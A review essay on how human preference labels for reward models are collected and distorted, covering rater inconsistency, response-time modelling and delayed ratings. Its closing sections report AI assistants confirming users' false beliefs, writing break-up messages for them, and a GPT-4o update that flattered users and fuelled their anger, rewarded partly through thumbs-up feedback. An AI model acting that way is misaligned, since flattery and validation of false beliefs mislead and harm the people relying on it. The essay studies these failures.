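One estimate is that repeating 5% of items to check raters' consistency would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. The same source recommends 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random on easy pairs but not to rank raters. Over 20 repeats, a person whose true self-agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%, so a strict cut-off would penalize some raters for bad luck.

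### Asking for a score instead of a comparison

A developer can also change the question by having raters score each answer separately and treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students score answers separately and compare them directly, using the same material at different times. The two methods gave the same result 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible result. In another 28% of cases, students had a preference in one format but not the other. In the remaining 12%, they preferred opposite answers.

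The change of format may not explain all of the students' inconsistency. People in the memory study did not repeat their choice about a third of the time when the question stayed the same, so the students might also have disagreed with themselves if they had made the same comparison twice. To separate the effect of the format from ordinary instability, a study would need to repeat questions both in the same format and in a different one.

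An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a larger mismatch, with human scores and comparisons disagreeing on 58% of 500 pairs. Tied scores probably account for part of this, since raters gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7, and a tie counted as a disagreement whenever the direct comparison produced a winner. The pairs with conflicting results were also closer in perceived quality. But some of the conflict seems to come from raters attending to different things when scoring answers than when comparing them. In some pairs, they gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both together. People answering Slovic's road-safety question similarly weighted cost and lives differently depending on how they had to answer.

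The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of several answers. When people judged the selections by comparison, the comparison-trained model had an advantage of 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and the score-trained model had 5.3. When people gave scores, the comparison-trained model's advantage was 4 points and the score-trained model's was 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

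Neither comparison nor scoring clearly makes raters agree more. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, two raters gave the same preference 59% of the time when comparing and 54% when scoring, but they gave opposite preferences slightly less often when scoring. The contentious items overlapped by only about 25% between formats, so a developer who discards contentious pairs would discard mostly different ones after switching formats.

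### Defending a choice they did not make

In experiments on choice blindness, people choose between two things, and the researcher secretly swaps the one they picked for the other. In the original study, by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces. They noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and often gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

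Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether 50 online raters would object when an answer they had rejected was presented as their choice. Each rater compared 20 pairs of chat answers from the Anthropic dataset. After half of the comparisons, the rater saw a new page with one answer, labeled as their selection, and was asked to justify it. On four of these pages, the answer was the one the rater had rejected. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

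One rater picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer as the rater's choice, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. But only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. In 34.5%, the rater gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

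Raters could notice the swap without objecting to it. Nine people described it in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had never objected during the task. Others may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or may not have wanted to argue with the website that was paying them. The page also showed only one answer, so raters had to rely on memory to spot the change.

The raters had already made their choices when the swaps happened, and a normal labelling platform would have recorded those choices correctly. The 91% of swaps that passed without objection is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, although Wu treats the missed swaps as a threat to the labels. The experiment is better evidence about justifications, since people can write a plausible reason for either answer. Even when raters give their reasons after the label is final, a developer shouldn't treat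 a fluent reason as proof that the rater had a settled preference. Keeping both answers on the screen would also help.

### How many wrong labels a reward model absorbs

Wu then measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by training them on about 160,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset with some of the labels flipped at random. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

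The average reward gap between the picked and the rejected answer shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap can shrink without changing accuracy. If raters pick A over B 90% of the time, the reward gap is 2.2. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, A wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the gap falls to about 1.05. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the order of the answers, and A still has the higher score.

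That is partly reassuring, because a model that keeps the right order can still pick the better answer. Errors do more harm when they concentrate on close pairs. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after the same number of random flips. Raters do seem to waver most on close pairs, as the people who returned after three days did on their slight preferences. But raters flip such pairs only some of the time, while Wu flipped every one, so ordinary wavering should do less harm.

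Better statistical tests can detect flipped labels even when only 10% are flipped, but they require the developer to train several models or to have a clean set of labels for comparison. Showing raters some of the same pairs again is simpler and measures label instability directly.

### What reading patterns reveal

Instability might also show in how raters read. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, raters went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials. In 38% of trials they went back to the answer they later chose, and in 25% to the one they later rejected.

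Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Raters who disagreed also moved between parts of the text slightly more often, an average of 2.56 times compared with 2.42.

Making raters re-read may not improve their labels. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the answer they then chose. They may already have decided and been making a final check, which is easiest when one answer is plainly better. If so, an obvious winner would explain both the re-reading and the agreement, and forcing raters to re-read a close pair would not make them agree more.

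The same problem affects slow reading and going back and forth. People hesitate and disagree when two answers are nearly equal in quality, and models of response time also predict the hesitation. If the difficulty of the choice causes both, slow labels will look worse than quick ones even if the extra time improved every label. Conversely, careful raters may re-read more and also make better judgments for other reasons, such as knowing the subject. De Langis and colleagues found no link between re-reading and how similar the two answers were in meaning, but that doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation, because two very different answers can be equally good.

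Agreement is also a doubtful measure of quality, since raters can share a bias. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. How fast the students worked had no meaningful link with whether they agreed. Their agreement was 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) on tweets that all three had labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 on tweets labelled more than a day apart. A tweet's sentiment does not depend on when people read it. The students may have been fresher in the early batches, when they worked at similar times, or they may have conferred although they were supposed to work alone.

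To find out whether slower labelling helps, a developer would have to randomly assign raters to a quick or a slow procedure and give both groups the same pairs of responses. Some pairs should contain known errors, so that the test measures whether raters catch more errors as well as whether they agree more. The developer should also repeat some pairs within each group, because quick and slow labels may differ only because raters sometimes change their answers when they see the same pair again, even at the same speed.

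## What response times reveal about preferences

People usually take longer to choose between answers they like about equally, so a rater's response time might show how strongly they prefer the one they pick. Researchers have recently developed methods for training reward models that use this idea. Most of these methods use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first developed for research on memory and perception. The model also gives a precise account of how hurrying affects a choice.

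### The drift-diffusion model

The model represents a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts at an average rate v, which represents how much more the rater values answer A than answer B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A if the total reaches an upper boundary at +a first, or B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a first. A rater with a larger a waits for more evidence, so they decide more slowly and more consistently.

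If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2av.

Now score a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1. The mean choice is P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh and leaves

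mean choice / mean time = v / a

The same result follows from the running total. At the moment of decision, the total is either +a or −a, so its average is a times the mean choice. Its average is also v times the mean decision time, because the noise averages out to zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula.

The table compares a strong preference with a weak one, first with a boundary of 1 and then with a boundary of 0.5, which time pressure might produce.

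| Difference in value (v) | Boundary (a) | Share picking A | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.4 |

At either boundary, the last column shows that one preference is ten times as strong as the other. Such differences are hard to see from choices alone once nearly everyone agrees. If v doubles from 2 to 4 with a boundary of 1, the share picking A rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, and a developer would need hundreds of labels for the same pair to detect the change. The mean response time, however, falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

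*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) concludes that response times add the most information when preferences are strong and very little when they are weak. For a single pair with a boundary of 1, the model implies that a timed label gives as much information about the preference strength v as seven untimed labels when v is 2, but only about 3% more than one untimed label when v is 0.2. Response times therefore help least with close pairs, where the developer is least sure which answer is better.

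### Whether haste adds noise or bias

In the table, halving the boundary lowers the majorities from 98% to 88% and from 60% to 55%, but most raters still pick A. Haste adds noise, and more labels can make up for it. A developer needs about 67 labels at 60%, or about 270 at 55%, to have a 95% chance that the majority picks A. Each hurried decision takes only a quarter as long, so the total deciding time is almost the same, but four times as many raters have to read the answers.

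Under dual-process accounts, if raters' first reaction favours B but reflection favours A, they will mostly pick B when hurried, and collecting more labels won't correct this. The drift-diffusion model can produce the same result if the accumulated evidence starts closer to one boundary. Suppose the drift rate v is 0.5 in favour of A, but the evidence starts at −0.25, on B's side. With boundaries at ±1, raters pick A 61% of the time. With boundaries at ±0.5, they pick A only 35% of the time, because the drift has less time to overcome the starting bias.

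An experiment could distinguish noise from bias by having the same raters judge similar pairs with and without a deadline, in random order. If haste only adds noise, each rater's hurried choices should move towards an even split without crossing it. Choices that cross 50% or become more lopsided need another explanation. Researchers have to compare each rater's choices separately, because noise alone can reverse the majority in a mixed pool. This can happen when many people lean weakly towards A and a few strongly prefer B, since haste brings the weak preferences close to an even split first.

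Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested how time limits and forced delays affect generosity. Each of 102 people made 200 choices about sharing money with a stranger, such as whether to take 95 and leave the stranger 18, or take 85 and leave 21. They had to make 50 of the choices within two seconds and 50 only after looking at the options for ten seconds. They made the other 100 at their own pace.

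Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish, whereas noise alone would have had the opposite effect. When people had to wait before choosing, selfish people became less selfish, while the change among generous people could have been due to chance. Chen and Krajbich explain this by proposing that people start out leaning towards the option they usually choose. Even with two seconds to answer, people chose faster when the options differed more in value to them, which suggests that they were still comparing the amounts. Such a bias is therefore not necessarily evidence of two separate kinds of thinking.

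Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, an average over everyone could have hidden both changes. That may be one reason Tinghög and colleagues found no clear effect of time pressure on charitable giving.

Time pressure can also shift a whole group's choices in the same direction. In the gambling experiment in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, participants chose the safe option more often as time pressure increased, regardless of which option they had chosen most often before. They also became more likely to repeat their most frequent choice as the session went on. A rater who has preferred the longer answer all morning might similarly start the afternoon biased towards longer answers, and a reward model would learn that bias along with the rater's real preferences.

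### Why a fast choice need not be intuitive

Some psychologists have argued that if people choose one kind of option faster, it must be the intuitive one. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, tested this with 25 people who made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous split of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, so selfishness looked intuitive. But people picked the selfish option 64% of the time, and it was much more attractive than the generous option in more of the questions than the reverse. When the researchers compared choices with equal differences in value, neither kind was reliably faster.

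Krajbich and colleagues showed that the selection of questions can create a gap in response times between two kinds of choice. In a dataset of 41 people choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later, taking the immediate money took about as long as choosing to wait. When the researchers kept only the questions that made the immediate money especially attractive, taking it was significantly faster. In a separate experiment, players decided how much money to pay into a shared fund. An influential earlier study had found that fast players paid in more. The researchers reproduced, removed and reversed that pattern by changing how much each contribution paid back.

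*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* notes that even the faster of two groups may have taken long enough to deliberate. A developer who discarded fast labels as thoughtless would lose many that people gave quickly because one answer was plainly better.

### Training reward models on choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses the ratio of mean choice to mean response time in a program that has to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of their time. The program asks the person to choose between pairs of options, estimates their preferences and drops the least promising options. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing datasets and ran simulations with the fitted values. The program was consistently less likely to name the wrong favourite when it used response times.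 The simulations favoured the method because they were based on the fitted model, which real people may not follow so closely.

The ratio needs several labels for the same pair, while developers often have only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the problem by working in two stages. They first make a rough estimate r₀ of the difference in value and an estimate t of the expected time for each pair. They then train the final estimate r to minimize

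(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and T is the observed time, with the boundary set to 1. Suppose r₀ is 2 and t is 0.48. If the rater picks A after 0.30 units, the best-fitting r for that label is 2.8. If the rater picks A after 0.80 units, it is 0.75. A quick pick of A therefore raises the estimate and a slow one lowers it.

With this loss, small errors in r₀ and t barely affect the final result. Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows far more slowly. Their largest test used a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times. The test confirms that the method works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it doesn't test whether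 they do.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a reward model that must adapt to a new person from a few examples without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer network cannot do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, however many examples it sees, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof concerns a network that applies one fixed linear rule to everybody. Ordinary logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would recover their preferences up to scale, so the paper overstates its result when it describes the task as fundamentally impossible without response times.

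One experiment used real response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples from an unfamiliar group of people, a small language model correctly predicted 63.1% of further choices without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, including response times improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to score the two options further apart in the faster ones. It never compares one rater's speed with another's, so a habitually slow rater does not seem indifferent to everything. On simulated data, it matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% as many labels.

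The same method got nothing useful from response times when applied to real labels for chat answers from MultiPref's 227 raters. Those times also covered other questions, so the failure may be due more to how they were recorded than to the idea. Ranking the comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. However, measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, while recording response times takes almost no extra effort.

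### The average preference of an anonymous pool

Most of these methods assume either that all raters share one set of preferences or that the developer knows which labels came from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* drops both assumptions and aims to recover the average of v across raters with different preferences when each rater is anonymous and gives only one label.

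Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer B (v = −3). The average preference is −0.2, in favour of B. But with a boundary of 1, raters pick A 59% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices would score A higher, even with more labels. Dividing the pool's mean choice by its mean response time gives 0.21, still in favour of A, because people with strong preferences decide quickly and so contribute little to the mean time.

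The solution is to weight each label according to how long it took, then average the weighted labels. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater with a given v takes as long on average to pick A as to pick B. The average of choice multiplied by weight is therefore tanh(av) multiplied by the average weight. This equals v for every v only if the average weight is always v / tanh(av). The paper proves that only one smooth function of time meets this condition. Its exact form is a ratio of two infinite sums, but for quick labels it is close to a/t − 1/a.

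With a boundary of 1, a pick of A counts as +3 after 0.25 time units, about +1 after 0.5, +0.16 after 1 and almost 0 after 2. Picks of B count the same with a minus sign. In the example, the few quick picks of B outweigh the many slower picks of A, so the average approaches −0.2 given enough labels.

The developer also has to estimate the boundary, and can do so from the shortest response times. The farther away the boundary is, the rarer very quick labels are, even from people with strong preferences. To handle many pairs of answers, the method represents each answer as a set of features and fits a linear regression to the weighted labels.

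In simulations, adding more labels eventually stopped reducing the error from choices alone but kept reducing the error of the timed method. In the test on real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how closely each method matched that average without knowing who made each choice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the timed method reached about 0.998 and choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores were close to perfect, and the task had only two features (the sum of money and the delay), so the test provides little evidence about how much response times would help with chat answers.

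### Reading time, distraction and caution

Judging chat answers involves far more reading than choosing between sums of money. An extra 100 words takes about 25 seconds to read, roughly half the median time that He and colleagues measured for a whole judgment. A developer who counted this reading time as deciding time would conclude that raters feel strongly about short answers and hardly care about long ones. The position of a mistake also affects response time, since raters who stop reading early will reject an answer sooner if the mistake is in its first line.

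*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that ignoring the time people spend taking in the options made little difference, but it assumed that this time was the same for every pair. The method for anonymous pools is more sensitive to this delay, and even a short, fixed one makes its basic estimate of the boundary grow without limit as labels accumulate. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* corrects for a constant delay, but leaves delays that vary randomly or between raters to future work.

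Careless raters harm that method more than distracted ones do. If a rater answers the phone halfway through, the long response time gives the label almost no weight. But a rater who clicks after 0.1 units gets a weight of 9, as much as 58 raters combined who each took 1 unit. If careless raters click at random, their errors cancel out on average, although the estimate becomes much noisier. If they click on whichever answer looks longer, the reward model will learn that people strongly prefer longer answers.

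Differences in caution are harder to correct. In the table, halving the boundary doubled the apparent strength of every preference, so a hasty rater appears to care twice as much. The method for anonymous pools assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If they don't, its estimate of the boundary tends towards the lowest in the pool as labels accumulate. Suppose most raters have a boundary of 1, but a hasty minority pulls the estimate down to 0.5. A careful rater's pick after 0.5 units should count as about 1, but would count as 0.008.

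The paper suggests estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as raters who used the same interface. That works only if people within a group are about equally cautious. A developer could instead have every rater label a common set of short pairs and estimate each person's boundary from those, but that would give up the anonymity the method was designed to preserve.

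## Ratings given at once and ratings given later

Response times cover only the seconds or minutes before a rater chooses. Many faults in an answer become apparent later, once the person has cooked the recipe, sent the email or checked the claim elsewhere. A hindsight rating is one that someone gives after seeing an answer's consequences. These ratings are slow to collect, which is one reason some researchers train models on simulated hindsight instead.

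### The same answer two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects an early and a late rating of the same conversation. Eight people ran it for two weeks while they used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as usual. When a conversation concerned one of nine practical topics, such as travel or job applications, a pop-up invited the user to rate it on five-point scales. When the user later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, the extension showed the conversation again and offered the chance to rate it a second time.

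The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Participants mostly rated the answers lower the second time, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which would be overwhelming evidence if each rating counted separately, but the reported p-value is 0.068. The test gives that value when only four cases change, all in the same direction, so the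 researchers probably compared each participant's average ratings and found that only four of the eight had changed their view of clarity.

Some of the changes would have happened without any new experience. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat about a third of their choices after three days, though they had learned nothing new about the answers. If participants first rated most answers as very clear and harmless, even random changes would lower the clarity ratings and raise the harmfulness ratings, because the scales left no room to move the other way. The follow-up also asked whether participants would rate the conversation differently now, which encourages changes. A comparison group that gave second ratings after the same delay, but without a related email, would show how much of the drop came from events in between.

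The email is only a rough sign that something happened. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and an email about a course may not indicate whether the help was any good. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the email doesn't show that the user acted on the advice, and that some revisions may come from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known.

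The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had said, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another read several research papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third said the repeated surveys made them notice how readily the chatbot gave praise. The first two had learned something about the answer, but the third became more critical just from being asked more questions about it.

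The participant first rated the answer about the workplace policy highly for stating the rule confidently, then lowered the rating after finding that the rule was out of date. The two ratings would therefore train a model differently. A developer would want the later one here, because the participant had by then corrected a factual error.

Later judgments are not always harsher. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of participants reported a sudden insight after a chatbot session, compared with 19.3% of a control group. Among those who replied a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%, although people who had found the session useless may have been less likely to reply. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), who used a chatbot over several sessions, rated its answers equally appropriate throughout and rated the chatbot slightly more competent each time. They rated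 a new conversation each time, so their ratings reflect growing familiarity rather than hindsight.

### Asking what the answer is for

A developer can ask raters to consider a longer-term aim without making them wait. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, did this with answers to personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They call an answer oracular if it hands the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer recommends doing one, while a less oracular one might describe what a PhD involves or encourage the person to reflect.

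The researchers retrained four small models to give fewer oracular answers, then showed 198 raters ten pairs of answers each, with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained model. They randomly split the raters into two groups. One group was asked which answer they preferred, and chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. The other was asked which answer they would choose if their aim was to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves, and chose the less oracular one 53% of the time.

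In the Bradley-Terry model, the less oracular answer's reward goes from 0.16 below the other answer's to 0.12 above it. Both gaps are small but have opposite signs, so the wording of the question would determine which style a reward model favoured on average. The difference between the groups is better supported than the 53% result alone, which was barely distinguishable from an even split even in a test that treated each rater's ten choices as independent.

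The groups differed only in the question they were asked. Neither had extra time, and nobody experienced the consequences of following the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that people come to prefer less oracular answers after reflection. The researchers gave the second group a goal to consider, and its wording came close to describing the retrained answers. Even so, those raters chose the oracular answer 47% of the time. They may have found the retrained answers worse in other ways. When Cheng and colleagues scored the models' answers for quality with an existing reward model, scores fell most for the models that had become least oracular.

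The same researchers got closer to people's considered views by showing 52 users an analysis of their past conversations. The participants uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 141,000 messages in all, and a language model sorted the personal requests into eight kinds. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common kind, but participants had ranked it fourth when they described their habits beforehand. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent kind.

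After seeing the analysis, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion, 6 leaned towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance. Their messages about work and learning were already close to that balance, with 14.7% asking for a verdict or a script and 14.4% asking for help with thinking. In messages about relationships, 14.8% asked for a verdict or a script and 10.5% asked for help with thinking.

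These replies illustrate the second-order desires that Frankfurt described, since some participants kept asking for verdicts and wished they did not. One wrote that they felt "a little gross" on seeing the figures. But the analysis had labelled the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first, so more neutral labels might have produced less regret.

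### Teaching raters how to choose

Whereas the self-discovery question changed the raters' goal, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, kept the goal fixed and changed how people turned it into choices. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move lost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the destination earned 50. Participants learned these values first, so they all knew what counted as good.

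People can compare two clips by adding up the points scored in each, or by considering how far each move fell short of the best one available, which the researchers call regret. If one vehicle collects a coin while driving away from the destination and another drives straight to the destination, counting points favors the first clip, while judging by regret favors the second. A learning program built on one rule will draw wrong conclusions from the labels of people who follow the other.

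The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen rule. Displaying each clip's points or regret worked for both rules, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate the points or the regret also worked for both, with ten people per group. Changing only the question had much smaller effects. Nine people who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" leaned slightly more towards counting points than nine who were asked "Which path do you prefer?". Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one new question moved people towards a rule the researchers had not intended.

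Training did not always carry over to a new task. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged clips from another, those who had learned to count points continued to do so, but those who had learned to calculate regret chose much like untrained people and reported more difficulty concentrating. Untrained people already followed the regret rule fairly well, and the researchers suggest that raters might do better to judge regret by intuition than to calculate it. In this case, quick judgment already took account of what comes next, and calculation mainly added fatigue.

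Labels that fit the chosen rule more closely are not necessarily more useful. In the first training experiment, people who had learned to count points followed the rule well, but a program trained on their labels often performed worse than one trained on labels from people who hadn't learned to count points. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, since different sets of values can produce the same labels. For a single chat answer, the rules mostly produce the same labels. The choice between them matters more when raters judge a long conversation or an AI agent's work over many steps, where a good result so far can hide a poor decision.

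### Experiments that vary the time

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gives some raters more time than others to judge AI answers. The closest experiments vary the time allowed for a different task, or vary a different delay.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule, either under time pressure or after a forced delay. Those who waited kept more closely to the wording of the rule, apparently because the delay let them suppress an immediate moral reaction. If raters behave the same way, extra time could make them apply a developer's written guidelines more literally. That would help when a guideline is sound, but if it is badly drafted, the quick reaction might be a better guide to its purpose.

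In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 100 online workers between one and five minutes to write an opinion about a four-day working week. A timer submitted their text when the time ran out. The average number of distinct arguments rose from 1.9 with one minute to 2.4 with two and 3.3 with three, and then levelled off. The researchers recommend four minutes, but their results for three, four and five minutes are too close to tell apart.

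Much of the early gain probably came from having more time to type. Everyone had to write at least 30 words, and people with one minute averaged 31. People with five minutes averaged 77, which gave them more room for arguments, but they made fewer per hundred words (about 4.4, compared with 5.9). Raters who click on one of two answers don't have to type. The experiment also counted arguments without testing whether extra time changed anyone's opinion. In a second study, 72 people each received one of four prompts or timers meant to make them reflect for longer, and the quality of their writing did not differ clearly between the four groups. No group went without one, so the study can't show whether any of them helped.

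*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) randomly assigned online participants to work with or without a visible timer on a task with correct answers, and varied when an AI's suggestion appeared. Participants who saw the suggestion before forming their own view decided faster but accepted more of the AI's mistakes, with or without time pressure. They were using advice to make decisions, whereas a rater judges the advice itself, but the experiment suggests that a rater who reads a confident answer before thinking about the question may accept it even when not rushed.

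An AI's speed can also affect the signals that developers collect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed about 324,000 conversations on compar:IA, a website where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long to appear, visitors were an estimated two percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which 23% did on average. The delay had no clear effect on whether they voted for one of the chatbots. A developer who treated further questions as a sign of satisfaction would therefore train a model partly to be fast, which may be useful but is a poor measure of the content of its answers.

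### Thumbs-up ratings from Claude users

Users of chat assistants can also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Unlike most paid raters, they are judging answers to their own questions, but they usually do so before they know the outcome. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

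They looked for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's conspiracy theory, declare a partner "toxic", or write a complete break-up message for the user to send. In ordinary Claude traffic, the most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, and the potential for it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

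Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of harm drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, the share was well below average if users had acted or judged against their own values, but above average if they had adopted a false belief.

The ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. The signs of harm often included expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" from someone who had sent a message that Claude wrote. A user who has just complained about the advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. These ratings are close to hindsight ratings, but they would leave out users who felt the same regret and never returned to the conversation to say so.

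Users who had adopted a false belief gave high ratings because most of them still held it. Some had confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships, and they thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Asking them for new ratings a month later would probably not help, because a delay corrects a rating only if the person has discovered the error by then. A reward model trained on their ratings, early or late, would learn to reward responses that confirm such beliefs.

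Sharma and colleagues can't say how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who confide in an assistant may rate it more kindly whatever it replies, although the pattern was similar across subject areas. Users also rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for some other part. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. So this reward model did not show the preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs-up data suggest, but it did little to discourage them either.

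### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training.

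Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery. OpenAI had also compared a small share of users who were given the new version with other users, and those with the new version seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, reported that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

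OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company wrote that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

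In its fuller account, dated 2 May, OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs ratings and left the other changes in place, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode does show that quick approval can reward flattery during training and then mislead a developer into approving the flattering model when testing it.

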